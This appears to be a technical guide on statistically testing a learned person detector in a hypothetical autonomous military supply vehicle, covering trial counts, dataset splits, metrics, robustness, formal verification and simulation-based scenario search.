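For a limit of 1% and confidence of 95%, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or 298.07, so the team needs 299 trials without a failure. At 95% confidence, the number of trials needed for any small limit *p* is about 3/*p*.

The 95% describes the test plan, under which a vehicle with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that a vehicle that has passed is good, which also depends on how many of the vehicles tested are bad.

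If the plan allows one failure, the team has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) ≤ 1 − *C*

A computer finds *n* here by trying successive values, because no simple formula gives it. The table assumes 95% confidence and 15 minutes to set up and run each trial. The last column shows how a good vehicle, one that fails in only 0.1% of encounters, would do.

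| Requirement | Failures allowed | Trials | Hours on the range | Chance that the good vehicle passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% overall | 0 | 299 | 75 | 74% |
| Below 1% overall | 1 | 473 | 118 | 92% |
| Below 1% in each of five terrains | 0 | 1,495 | 374 | 22% |
| Below 0.1% overall | 0 | 2,995 | 749 | 5% |

Allowing no failures takes the fewest trials, but a contractor whose vehicle is ten times better than the 1% requirement would still fail the test about a quarter of the time by chance. Allowing one failure adds 174 trials and makes this much less likely. In the bottom row, the same vehicle is exactly at the limit, so the plan is designed to reject it.

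Judging each terrain separately takes five times as many trials. If 299 trials are instead spread over all five terrains, each gets about 60. Sixty trials without a failure support a failure limit of just under 5% for that terrain, rather than 1%. An overall figure can also hide a high failure rate in one terrain. A vehicle that fails in 4% of encounters in long grass and never fails elsewhere averages 0.8% over the five terrains, so it meets the overall requirement.

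A team cannot split the trials by every condition that might matter. Adding dusk as a separate category for each terrain would double the total to 2,990. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions. The team should use the hazard analysis to choose the few conditions to judge separately, such as long grass, which can hide someone lying down. It can vary clothing, cloud cover and the other conditions at random from one trial to the next.

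The formula also shows why range trials cannot establish that a collision is improbable. Demonstrating a limit of one in a million would take about three million clean trials, or 85 years of testing around the clock. A program that needs to demonstrate a limit that low has to combine its trials with other evidence, such as proof that an independent safeguard works when the detector fails.

### How learned systems break the assumptions

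The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent real use, and that they all test the same system.

Trials are independent if the result of one does not affect the chances in the next. A fixed detector will usually give the same output for the same image, so ten runs past one dummy in one spot at noon are closer to one trial than to ten. If the team runs each of 30 setups ten times, and all the runs in a setup turn out alike, its 300 trials count as only 30, which support a limit of about 9.5%. To avoid this, the team has to change the dummy, its position, the background and the light between runs, which makes each trial slower and more expensive.

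Representative trials contain the same mix of conditions as real use. Suppose the vehicle fails in 0.2% of encounters with people who are upright and 5% of encounters with people lying down. If one dummy in ten is lying down in the trials, the overall failure rate is 0.68%, and the vehicle meets the requirement. Around a camp where three people in ten are lying down, the rate is 1.64%. In this example the team at least knows that posture matters, but with a learned component, the condition that causes failures may be one that nobody thought to record.

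The assumption of an unchanged system is the easiest to break. If the contractor retrains the detector after 200 clean trials, the remaining 99 trials test a different system and, on their own, support a limit of about 3%. Even retraining on the same images may produce a different model, because chance plays a part in training. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to take this variation into account.

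If a system continues to learn in use, its test results describe it only as it was when tested. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable, yet it could affect how the vehicle handles other brown terrain. The simplest precaution is to freeze one version for the whole test campaign and save improvements for the next. The manual requires operational test plans to specify when, how and how often models are trained, and whether any training happens during test events.

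### Bayesian and sequential designs

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends two statistical approaches that can reduce the number of trials, but notes that programs need people with the expertise to use them.

In a Bayesian design, the team starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate based on what the team already knows, and updates it with the new results. Suppose the army's testers initially considered every failure rate equally likely, and the contractor then ran 200 clean trials on the same version of the vehicle, in the conditions the requirement covers. If the testers give those trials full weight, they need 98 clean trials of their own to conclude that the failure rate is 95% likely to be below 1%. If they give them half weight, they need 198.

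Almost all of this saving comes from trusting the contractor's data. If those 200 trials are worthless, perhaps because the contractor used the same few dummies throughout, the army's 98 trials support the 1% limit with only 63% confidence. A vehicle that fails in 2% of encounters would have a 14% chance of passing 98 trials, compared with 0.2% for the full 299. The testers should therefore agree on the prior before seeing any results and report the outcome with and without it. Simulated runs need the same care, because their weight depends on how well the simulation matches the test range.

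A Bayesian result has the advantage of giving the probability that the vehicle meets its requirement. Many officials wrongly think a confidence level is that probability.

In a sequential design, the team decides after each trial whether it has enough evidence to stop. Suppose the army will accept a risk of about 5% of passing a vehicle that fails in 1% of encounters, and about the same risk of rejecting one that fails in 0.1%. A fixed plan that meets both conditions takes 628 trials and allows two failures. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test in the 1940s that would pass the vehicle after 326 trials without a failure, or after 581 with one. It would reject the vehicle if a second failure came within the first 185 trials, and similar rules cover later failures. A vehicle with a failure rate of 0.1% would need a little over 400 trials on average. One that failed in 5%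 of encounters would usually be rejected within a day or two.

The program still has to book the range for a long campaign, because the saving is only an average. The trials also have to run in random order. If the team starts on gravel because the grass is wet, it may stop testing before the vehicle has driven through any long grass.

The team must also set the stopping rule in advance. Suppose it plans 299 clean trials, sees one failure and then decides to continue to 473, the correct total for a plan that allows one failure. The chance of passing a vehicle that fails in 1% of encounters rises from 5% to about 7.6%, because the vehicle has two opportunities to pass.

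Both approaches still require independent, representative trials of an unchanged system. A Bayesian design relies on these conditions even more, because the older data must meet them too.

### Writing the test strategy

The test strategy sets out what the program will test, when, how and for which decision. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), the program manager charters a team of test specialists to write it alongside the acquisition strategy. The team must finish it in time to support the request for proposals, which invites companies to bid. They update it, as appropriate, at each later program decision or after a major change in funding or capability.

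Manual 5000.101 lists eleven further elements for systems that use AI. The right-hand column gives examples for the supply vehicle.

| Required element | Example |
|---|---|
| Assessments of risk that determine how much testing to do | More trials in long grass, where the detector is most likely to miss someone |
| Data cards | Where and when the contractor took the training images, and who labeled them |
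| Process for building and maintaining test data | Who collects new images each season and keeps the reserved ones from the contractor |
| Model cards | The detector's purpose, its known weaknesses and its results at dusk |
| Model metrics | The share of people found, and the share of alarms that are real |
| Simulation plan, including checks on the simulation | Which dangerous encounters to simulate, and which range trials to compare them with |
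| Plan for evaluating people and machine together | Whether soldiers can predict when the vehicle will stop |
| Alignment with the department's AI ethical principles | Whether soldiers can switch the vehicle off when it behaves unexpectedly |
| Measures to evaluate again in service | The failure rate after a camera upgrade |
| System safety plan | Which trials address each hazard |
| Monitoring plan | Which changes in terrain, clothing or error rate call for more tests |

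If the vehicle uses several models, the strategy has to cover each one and their combined effect. A second network that estimates whether the ground is firm enough to drive on would need its own data card and metrics. It could also interact with the detector, for example by steering the vehicle off soft ground and toward a person.

The ethics entry is the hardest to test. The department's five principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, but its guidebook on autonomous systems acknowledges that there are no established standards for implementing or testing these principles. A concrete question about each principle, such as how quickly a soldier can shut the vehicle down, is more useful to a program than a general statement of support.

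The strategy is also a good place to record the trial calculation, including its assumptions, any prior and the stopping rule. If someone later cuts the planned range trials from 1,495 to 299, the document will show what the program has given up. For the armed version of the vehicle, much of this has to be ready for the senior review that precedes formal development, because the reviewers examine the test plans.

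### Buying access to data and models

Testers can count on only the data and records that the contract requires. In Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense directs test organizations to work with the program manager on contract terms that give them access to:

- the training and validation data
- the models, including their structure, trained parameters and training methods
- the developer's computing environment and configuration management network
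- documents on system safety, hardware and software assurance, and mission performance
- software emulations and the documents that define how components connect

Testers can check the training images for any that also appear in the test images, since overlap would inflate the score. They can use the trained parameters to confirm that the detector on the range is the one the contractor plans to deliver. The configuration records show which version produced each earlier result. Engineers can use an emulation to connect the detector to a simulated vehicle before the real vehicle exists.

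Besides access to the data, the program manager may need to secure data rights, because permission to inspect images in the contractor's office is different from permission to copy them. An army that may want another company to retrain the detector in five years needs to settle those rights in the first contract.

MIL-STD-882E is a useful starting point. It requires that both the contractor and the government have access to the system that tracks hazards, and that the government receive "government purpose rights" to the data in it. These rights generally let the government use the data for its own purposes and share them with other contractors working for it. But if the contract names the standard without listing any of its optional tasks, only the general requirements apply, so the program has to specify each additional task it wants. Leaving out the task that covers safety review of engineering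 changes would be a mistake for a vehicle whose detector will need regular retraining.

Other contract terms would also help. The Department of Defense warns that companies may use their own labels, formats and data management processes if the contract sets no standard, so a program can specify a format. It can also require notice before any retraining during a test campaign, settle who pays to repeat trials after the contractor changes the model, and ask for complete records of the contractor's own trials, including failures.

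Without naming any program, the department tells testers to expect some companies to claim that key data are proprietary and refuse to share them with independent government evaluators. If the supply vehicle hit several dummies in long grass, testers without the training images could not tell whether the detector had been trained on too few examples of long grass or had a deeper problem. They would have to rely on the contractor's explanation, and on its assurance that a retrained version had fixed the fault.

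The refusal would also mean more testing for the army. Suppose the contractor has run 200 clean trials in each of the five terrains. If the army had full records of those trials, it might give them full weight and need only 98 of its own in each terrain, or 490 in all. Without the records, it has no sound basis for a prior and has to run all 1,495 trials itself. The 1,005 extra trials would take about 250 hours at 15 minutes each.

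A program has more bargaining power before it awards the contract, when competing companies can include the data in their bids. After the award, it has to negotiate with one supplier, which knows that the program cannot test properly without the data and that finding another supplier could take years. The program can then pay what the supplier asks, collect its own images and run the extra trials, or remove long grass from the operating envelope and field a less useful vehicle.

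## Testing the learned component on its own

Testers can learn a good deal about the supply vehicle's detector before anyone installs it. They run it on recorded images that people have already labelled, then compare its output with the labels. A computer can score thousands of images in the 15 minutes that one range trial takes, so testers can find weaknesses fastest at this stage.

Testing the detector on its own requires access to it separately from the rest of the system. The Department of Defense acknowledges that the government sometimes cannot query a model in isolation. In that case, the department recommends testing the whole system for the usual failings of machine learning, such as sensitivity to small changes in input and poor worst-case performance. The army would then have to look for those failings on the range, where 60 encounters at dusk take 15 hours.

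### Why testers cannot try every image

Ellis and colleagues put the number of possible 256 by 256 color images at 16,777,216^65,536, or roughly 10^473,479. A computer that had tested a billion images a second since the universe began would have finished fewer than 10^27 of them.

Almost all of those images would look like random speckle, and the detector will never receive them. Excluding them still leaves a very large number of realistic images, because every small change in light, posture or vegetation makes a new one.

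Engineers can estimate how a car tire will perform between the conditions they tested. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, this is difficult with machine learning because no underlying theory describes how performance varies between tested points, and small changes in input often cause chaotic changes in output. A detector that finds someone at 30 meters and at 40 might miss the same person at 35. Testers can only try a sample of possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which images they use and who chose them.

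### Four sets of data

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 distinguishes four kinds of dataset. "Validation" has a narrower meaning for a dataset than for a whole system.

| Dataset | What it is for | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusting the detector's parameters | Developer, with access for testers |
| Validation | Checking progress during training and choosing settings | Developer, with access for testers |
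| Test | Measuring the finished model's abilities and limits | Developer and testers share it |
| Independent test | Judging how the model performs on new, operationally realistic cases | Government testers, who withhold it from the developer |

The training data may not be used to evaluate operational performance. The independent test set must share no images with the other three sets. It should contain both familiar and new kinds of scenes, allow for erroneous inputs, and grow over time. The program manager must appoint a "trusted agent" who helps build and maintain the test data, and the operational testers work with that agent to keep the independent set in reserve.

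Developers often rotate which data they use for training and which for checking. They might divide their images into five parts, train on four, check the result on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the check. Before doing so, they typically set aside 10 to 30 percent of the data for testing. The Department of Defense describes splitting that reserve between the developer and independent testers. This is convenient, but if the contractor took all the photographs, it has already seen the ones reserved for the independent testers, so the army would do better to collect its own.

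Leakage occurs when information about the test images reaches the people or software training the model. Suppose the contractor films soldiers on a track and randomly assigns individual frames to the training and test sets. Neighboring frames are almost identical, so many test images have a near-duplicate in the training set, even though no image appears twice. If 60% of the test frames have a near-duplicate, and the detector finds 99% of people in those frames and 90% in new scenes, it will score 95.4% on the test but find only 90% of people on a new track. Dividing the film by place and day, instead of by frame, prevents most of this leakage.

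Scores can leak information too. Suppose the contractor submits ten versions of the detector that would each find 95% of people in the long run, and the testers report each one's score on the same 500 images. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 96.5% by luck. The contractor may deliver that version in good faith, although it is no better than the others. To avoid this, testers can hold back some images for a single final run.

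### Scoring the person detector

Suppose the army's independent test set has 10,000 frames, and 500 of them show a person. The detector finds the person in 475 and raises a false alarm in 190 of the others:

| | Detector reports a person | Detector reports nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Person present | 475 | 25 |
| Nobody present | 190 | 9,310 |

Three common measures come from this table:

- Recall is the share of people that the detector finds: 475 / 500 = 95%.
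- Precision is the share of its reports that are correct: 475 / 665 = 71.4%.
- Accuracy is the share of all frames that it gets right: (475 + 9,310) / 10,000 = 97.85%.

Accuracy is the least useful of these. A detector that never reported anyone would be right about all 9,500 empty frames and score 95%. The Department of Defense makes the same point with a model that always predicts no terrorist attack, which would be useless despite being almost perfectly accurate.

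Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how often people appear. The detector raises a false alarm in 2% of empty frames. On a remote route where only one frame in 1,000 shows a person, it would have a precision of about 4.5%, meaning over 95% of its reports would be wrong. A contractor could raise the figure by adding more pictures of people to the test set, without improving the detector.

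The detector gives each possible person a confidence score and reports only those above a threshold. Engineers can lower the threshold to find more people, but this also causes more false alarms. Some teams combine recall and precision into one number, the F1 score, which is 81.5% here. A detector with recall and precision swapped would have the same F1 score but miss 143 people instead of 25. The department therefore wants testers to check that the measures used in training and assessment reflect what matters to the soldiers who will use the system.

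Testers also need to break averages down by condition. Suppose 60 of the 500 frames with a person were taken at dusk. The detector finds the person in 45 of those frames (75%) and in 430 of the 440 taken in other light (97.7%). The overall recall of 95% hides the problem because only 12% of the frames were taken at dusk. If half of the people the vehicle meets are encountered at dusk, overall recall falls to about 86%.

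Sixty frames are also a small sample, so even if they are independent, the true figure for dusk could plausibly be from 63% to 84%. The testers have enough dusk images to know that the weakness exists, but they need more to measure it.

### From frames to encounters

The vehicle must stop in more than 99% of encounters. Recall of 95% per frame does not mean that the vehicle fails to stop in 5% of encounters, because the camera photographs the same person many times.

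A detector's miss rate on single frames does not determine how often the vehicle will fail to stop for someone. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second and the vehicle has two seconds to notice a person and start braking, so the detector gets 20 chances. In single frames taken at dusk, it misses a quarter of the people. If the misses were independent and one detection were enough to stop the vehicle, the chance of 20 misses in a row would be less than one in a trillion. But if the misses occurred because a quarter of the people were lying in deep shadow and stayed invisible throughout the approach, the vehicle would fail in a quarter of its dusk encounters, with the same single-frame miss rate.

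A false-alarm rate is just as hard to convert into a rate of needless stops. At ten frames a second, a 2% rate produces a false alarm about every five seconds, so the vehicle cannot stop for each one. Engineers might make the planner wait for three detections in a row, which adds a meter to the stopping distance at five meters a second. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, the vehicle would then make a needless stop every three or four hours, but a bush that looks like a crouching soldier can cause false alarms in frame after frame and would still stop the vehicle every time.

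Scoring whole film sequences lets testers record how far away each person was when the detector first reported them steadily. It cannot show how the planner and brakes would have responded, so it does not replace the 299 clean trials on the range.

### Calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Testers group its reports by score and compare each group with the labels. Of 200 reports with a confidence of about 90%, around 180 should be real people. If only 150 are, the detector is overconfident.

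This matters if the planner uses the scores, for example by slowing down at 50% and stopping at 80%. Ellis and colleagues consider such estimates useful because perception will probably never be fully accurate. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) deals with similar estimates for aircraft that use cameras to land. No recent calibration figures for a military person detector appear to be public.

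A common summary is the average gap between confidence and results, weighted by the number of reports in each group, but it can hide a serious fault. If the 200 reports that the planner trusts most are off by 15 percentage points, and the detector makes another 300 at 60% confidence of which exactly 180 are correct, the average gap over all 500 is only six points. Testers should therefore check the high scores separately, and dusk separately from daylight. The check also leaves out anyone the detector misses, because a person with no score does not appear in any group.

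### Noise and deliberate attack

Robustness tests measure how performance changes as the input gets worse. Testers can take images that the detector handles well, add blur, rain or dust in small steps, and plot recall at each step. The Department of Defense suggests asking whether performance degrades gracefully or fails suddenly at the edge of the tested conditions. If recall declines gradually, the army can set a limit on dust, but if it holds steady and then collapses, the limit needs a wide margin. Artificial dust may differ from real dust in ways that affect the network but that no person would notice, so some of the images should be taken through a dirty lens.

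An enemy would look for the worst possible change to the image instead of a typical one. Someone with the detector's parameters can calculate which pixel changes would most reduce its confidence. In the field, an attacker might hide a person by printing a pattern on their clothing, or stop a convoy by putting up boards that the detector mistakes for people. Component tests show whether such changes can fool the network, while live fire testing covers attacks on the complete system.

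*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three small networks that recognize traffic signs. The test used three images for each network and allowed every pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255, so a person might not notice the smaller changes. In 43 of the 45 cases, the competition's winning tool found a change that made the network misread the sign. In the other two, it could not determine whether one existed.

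Nine images are too few to establish a general failure rate, and these networks use heavily simplified parameters to save computing power. But one of them had correctly recognized 96.45% of ordinary test images, so a good score on such images is poor evidence that a network can resist attack.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The same traffic-sign network became less accurate when its developers, who had trained it on German signs, tested it on Belgian and Chinese ones. They kept only the types of sign that also appear in the German set. Kaulen and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 96.45% in Germany to 88.17% in Belgium and 81.50% in China. The networks date from 2023, and newer ones may lose less accuracy. Still, a program that tests its detector at one American base should expect some loss elsewhere, and it needs images from those other places to measure that loss.

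Testers also need to know whether the system can detect unfamiliar surroundings. The supply vehicle has to stop in fog, which lies outside its operating envelope. Testers can mix foggy images with ordinary ones and count how many of each the software flags. False warnings matter as well as missed fog. If the software flagged 1% of ordinary frames, it would raise a false warning every ten seconds, and soldiers would soon want to switch the warning off.

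To find out whether the detector relies on helmets, testers can cover the helmets in a set of images and run the detector on them again. The Department of Defense describes related techniques that estimate which parts of an input influence the output most. These can help testers decide what new images to collect, but a person still has to interpret the map of influential pixels.

### Measuring whether the tests are enough

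Programmers often judge a set of tests by code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests have run. Code coverage means little for a neural network, because almost any image runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is one of a network's small computing units, and it counts as covered if at least one test input raises its output above a chosen threshold. In the paper's experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that the measure could expose gaps in a large test set.

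Later experiments were less encouraging about neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reported that as few as 25 random inputs can cover nearly all neurons, and that new corner cases still turned up after coverage had reached 100%. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that higher coverage does not reliably go with greater robustness. Researchers also tried finer versions, including one described in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that divides each neuron's normal range into sections and measures how thoroughly the tests cover them.

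The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) cites results in which surprise coverage correlated with finding errors, but measures based on neuron outputs did not. Surprise coverage compares the network's internal response to each test input with its responses to the training data, so it favors tests that differ from that data.

Neural Coverage, a leading successor to neuron coverage, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower the result. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set still includes the first two. The measure's inventors proposed counting only the tests that raise the value,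 but then the order of the tests matters. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the result by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a program could not use it to decide when to stop testing.

Examining the images makes more sense for a buyer. In Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense gives two examples of criteria for adequate testing: how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether they contain the combinations of features found in real operations.

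The supply vehicle's envelope has five terrains, two kinds of light, two kinds of weather, four postures and two kinds of clothing, and a person may be fully visible or partly hidden. That makes 320 combinations but only 116 pairs of features, such as rain with sand. About 20 well-chosen setups could include every pair. Those setups may still omit a person lying in long grass at dusk, so testers should add the combinations of three or more features that the hazard analysis identifies.

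People choose the features in such a list, and they may miss one that affects the network's behavior. Kim and colleagues describe Input Domain Coverage, which avoids this by having a second network extract features from the images and then measuring which combinations the tests cover. They report a strong correlation between this coverage and finding faults. But a learned feature may have no obvious meaning, so a tester who finds a gap may not know what to photograph. A sensible program would use both approaches and treat neither coverage figure as a pass mark.

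### What formal verification can prove

Instead of testing a sample of inputs, a formal verification tool tries to prove that a network's output has a given property for every input in a set, or to find a counterexample. The tester supplies the network, the set and the property. For an image network, the set is often one photograph plus every version of it whose pixels differ by less than a small amount. A proof therefore covers a vast number of images, but they are all nearly identical.

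The competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe gives the clearest view of what the tools could do in 2025. These are some of the results for the overall winner, alpha-beta-CROWN:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, five numerical inputs | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, 32 by 32 pixels | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
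| Image classifiers, 32 by 32 pixels | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Image classifier, 224 by 224 pixels | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Object detector, 52 by 52 pixels | Much smaller than the standard version | 61 | 0 | 11 |

When researchers first tried to verify the collision-avoidance networks, some properties took days to check and other checks never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 properties, taking no more than about two minutes per property.

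What can be proved depends on more than a network's size. The tool settled every question about the network with 138 million parameters, though some of those questions allowed only one pixel to change. It left over a third of the questions about the tiny transformers undecided, partly because transformers involve more complicated mathematics. The table probably understates what a tester with more time could prove, because the time limit for the transformers and the smaller classifiers was 100 seconds and the researchers who set those questions had removed many easy ones.

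The object detector is the most similar to the supply vehicle's, but its images are so small that a distant person would fill only a few pixels. Another benchmark, for indoor robots, tested whether a network would still recognize an object after the camera moved. The winner proved 94 of 100 cases, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimeter, far smaller than the shaking of a camera on an off-road vehicle. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) similarly had to simplify a runway detector, shrinking the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and reducing the task to deciding whether a runway was visible. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a comparison of tools for aircraft collision avoidance, which found no tool that was both complete, meaning able to settle any question given enough time, and practical for large networks.

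Testers should also check the proofs. In one set of 50 questions, every property was false, but one competing tool reported 12 of them as proved and another reported 18. The organizers found counterexamples that worked on one computer but not on another because the machines rounded numbers differently. A proof about the supply vehicle should therefore account for the arithmetic on the vehicle's own computer.

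The next round of the competition, VNN-COMP, was scheduled for July 2026, so these limits may have changed. Judging by the 2025 results, verification tools can't handle a full-size person detector except for narrow questions about single images. A small learned brake controller that takes in speed, distance and slope would be a much better candidate. Engineers might prove that it never releases the brakes while an obstacle is within five meters, provided its distance reading is correct.

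### What a pass allows

The Department of Defense sets no minimum score for learned components in Manual 5000.101. Its developmental test office has no formally approved policy for testing AI and refers testers to guidebooks in the meantime, according to an undated department web page. Each program has to choose its own pass marks, and the choice can decide whether a component passes. The invented detector passes if the army requires 95% recall overall, but fails at dusk if the army requires 95% in every kind of light. The contractor must then retrain it, or the army must give up driving at dusk.

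Once the detector passes, engineers can connect that version to the planner and install it on the vehicle's computer. The detector's weakness at dusk should also lead testers to run more dusk trials on the range and to start the simulation search for dangerous scenarios with dusk conditions.

The pass does not cover a retrained or compressed version, or conditions missing from the images. The program also cannot use it to claim that the vehicle meets its 1% limit, because nobody has yet measured an encounter. An official still has to accept the risk before a soldier walks in front of the moving vehicle.

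## Testing the whole system in simulation and on the range

Once engineers have installed the detector on the supply vehicle, testers can measure whether the vehicle stops for people, which is the purpose of the requirement. Most of this work is developmental testing, for which the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems is US programs' main source of advice. The department's test office held workshops on the subject in 2015, 2019 and 2022 and originally planned to publish the guidebook in 2024, according to the Department of War's *Autonomous Systems*.

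### Working parts, failing vehicle

The guidebook treats an autonomous system as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the supply vehicle, the camera observes, the detector and the map make sense of the images, the planner decides, and the brakes act. The loop can fail even when each part works well alone, because delay, noise or poor calibration in one step can grow into a serious problem in later steps.

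Suppose the planner's programmers assumed that the brakes respond in 0.2 seconds, but on a cold morning they take 0.5. At five meters a second, the vehicle travels 1.5 meters farther than planned, which uses up most of the two-meter gap it must leave. Separate tests of the detector and the planner would not reveal this.

Testers of the whole system have to trade breadth against realism. A simulation can cover a huge number of situations only because its makers have simplified the world, while range trials are accurate but slow and expensive. The Department of Defense says its range tools are outdated and its realistic simulations for autonomy are missing or at an early stage. A single project built most of the few existing tools for its own use. A program office should probably expect to pay for part of its own simulator.

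### The order of events

The department recommends a mix of test events, which a program adapts to its own system. For the supply vehicle, they might run roughly in this order:

| Event | What testers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Large-batch simulation | Run the driving software in a simulated world, faster than real time if possible | Which of many thousands of situations cause trouble |
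| Processor in the loop | Run the same software at normal speed on the vehicle's own computer | Whether decisions arrive in time |
| Operators in the loop | Connect that setup to a simulated control station and let soldiers use it | Whether soldiers trust the vehicle too much or too little |
| Live vehicle, simulated hazards | Drive the real vehicle while its software reacts to simulated people | How the vehicle moves in situations too dangerous to stage |
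| Live trials on a closed course | Drive the vehicle toward dummies | Whether the complete system stops |

Testers should expect to go through the list more than once. They start with a small part of the system, such as the detector and its camera, and run a large batch of inexpensive simulations. They then take the scenarios with uncertain outcomes to a more realistic test, setting aside those the part is certain to pass or fail because they would learn little from more runs of them. If the results match the simulation, the testers add more of the system and begin again. If they don't, the likely cause is a wrong model or assumption in the simulation, which engineers correct before repeating the batch.

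This saves a lot of range time, but when testers drop a scenario because the vehicle passes it easily in simulation, they are relying on the simulation to be right about it. A few range trials in supposedly easy conditions can check this without taking much range time.

Adding simulated people to a live test is harder for the supply vehicle, which uses cameras, than for a machine that gets its information by radio. Testers can insert a false "person ahead" report between the detector and the planner, but this doesn't test the detector. To test the detector too, they have to add a convincing person to the live camera images, at the right size and in the right light, many times a second.

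The Department of Defense also suggests trying the driving software on a stand-in vehicle first. Its example for aircraft starts with a simulated model, then moves to a small drone, a converted fighter, and finally the intended aircraft. A cheap buggy could stand in for the supply vehicle, though it would brake differently from a heavily loaded truck.

Whatever the vehicle, engineers should build in a log of its internal data, so that testers can trace a failed trial to its cause.

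### Covering every pair of conditions

Testers still have to choose the scenarios. If they vary six factors with three settings each, testing every combination would take 3^6 = 729 scenarios. But many faults may need only two conditions to coincide, such as rain and a low sun. There are 15 ways to pick two of the six factors, each with nine pairs of settings, for a total of 135 pairs.

One scenario contains 15 pairs, one for each choice of two factors, so a few scenarios can cover all 135. A set that does this is called a covering array. Here is one with 13 runs:

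| Run | Terrain | Light | Weather | Person | Speed (m/s) | Person appears at (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gravel | Dusk | Dry | Standing | 1 | 40 |
| 2 | Gravel | Midday | Drizzle | Crouching | 3 | 20 |
| 3 | Long grass | Dusk | Drizzle | Crouching | 3 | 30 |
| 4 | Short grass | Low sun | Dry | Crouching | 3 | 30 |
| 5 | Short grass | Midday | Rain | Standing | 3 | 30 |
| 6 | Short grass | Midday | Drizzle | Lying | 1 | 30 |
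| 7 | Short grass | Midday | Drizzle | Crouching | 5 | 40 |
| 8 | Gravel | Low sun | Rain | Lying | 5 | 30 |
| 9 | Short grass | Dusk | Rain | Lying | 5 | 20 |
| 10 | Long grass | Midday | Dry | Lying | 5 | 20 |
| 11 | Long grass | Low sun | Drizzle | Standing | 5 | 20 |
| 12 | Long grass | Low sun | Rain | Crouching | 1 | 20 |
| 13 | Long grass | Low sun | Rain | Lying | 3 | 40 |

Any two columns together contain all nine pairs of their settings. If run 9 fails and the others pass, testers can rule out every pair in run 9 that also occurs in a passing run, then examine the remaining pairs.

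As with the detector's test images, covering every pair can still leave out combinations of three. Long grass at dusk appears in run 3, a person lying in long grass in runs 10 and 13, and a person lying down at dusk in run 9, but no run has all three. There are 540 three-way combinations, and 13 runs can include at most 260 of them. Larger arrays cover every triple but require more runs.

A single run can also pass by luck. If the vehicle fails one time in five in rain at dusk, the one run that combines them has an 80% chance of passing. The array also leaves out values between its settings. A vehicle that stops for people who appear at 20 and 30 meters could still miss them at 24, if a bush in the simulated field hides their legs at that distance. Covering arrays make a good first batch of tests, but testers need another way to check the values in between.

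### Searching for the boundary

The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, searches for places where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, demonstrated it on a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle had to reach a goal on the far side of a two-kilometer area and get to a recovery point before its battery ran out. Three square obstacles, 400 meters on a side, stood in the way. The method works as follows:

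1. Testers define what can vary and how to score a run. Here they varied the east and north positions of the three obstacles, six numbers in all. Each run received two scores, for whether the vehicle reached the goal and whether it reached the recovery point.
2. The tool samples some scenarios, runs them in simulation and scores them.
3. It fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the scores. The model predicts the score of a scenario that nobody has run, using the results of similar ones, and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.
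4. The tool picks new scenarios where the predicted score changes steeply or the model is very uncertain, runs them and fits the model again. If it considered only uncertainty, it would end up spreading its runs evenly. If it considered only steepness, it would keep returning to boundaries it had already found.
5. When the runs are finished, a clustering algorithm groups scenarios with the same kind of result. The tool then looks for close neighbors in different groups and gives those pairs to the testers.

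If a pair shows that the supply vehicle stops for a person who appears 26 meters ahead on wet grass but hits one who appears at 25 meters, testers know where to spend their range time, and engineers can compare the two nearly identical recordings to see what went wrong. Testers can use the tool without reading the contractor's code because it needs only inputs and scores, but they do need a copy of the software that runs in their simulator.

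Mullins and colleagues tested the search on mathematical functions with known boundaries. It covered nearly all of the boundary with fewer than half the runs that an evenly spread sample needed. Adding a third dimension greatly increased the number of runs and made the boundary harder to find in the finished data. With 15,000 samples in three dimensions, the more precise of two grouping methods made no false identifications but found only 60.5% of the samples near a boundary. A real vehicle has far more than three factors to vary, so testers still have to choose carefully which ones to include.

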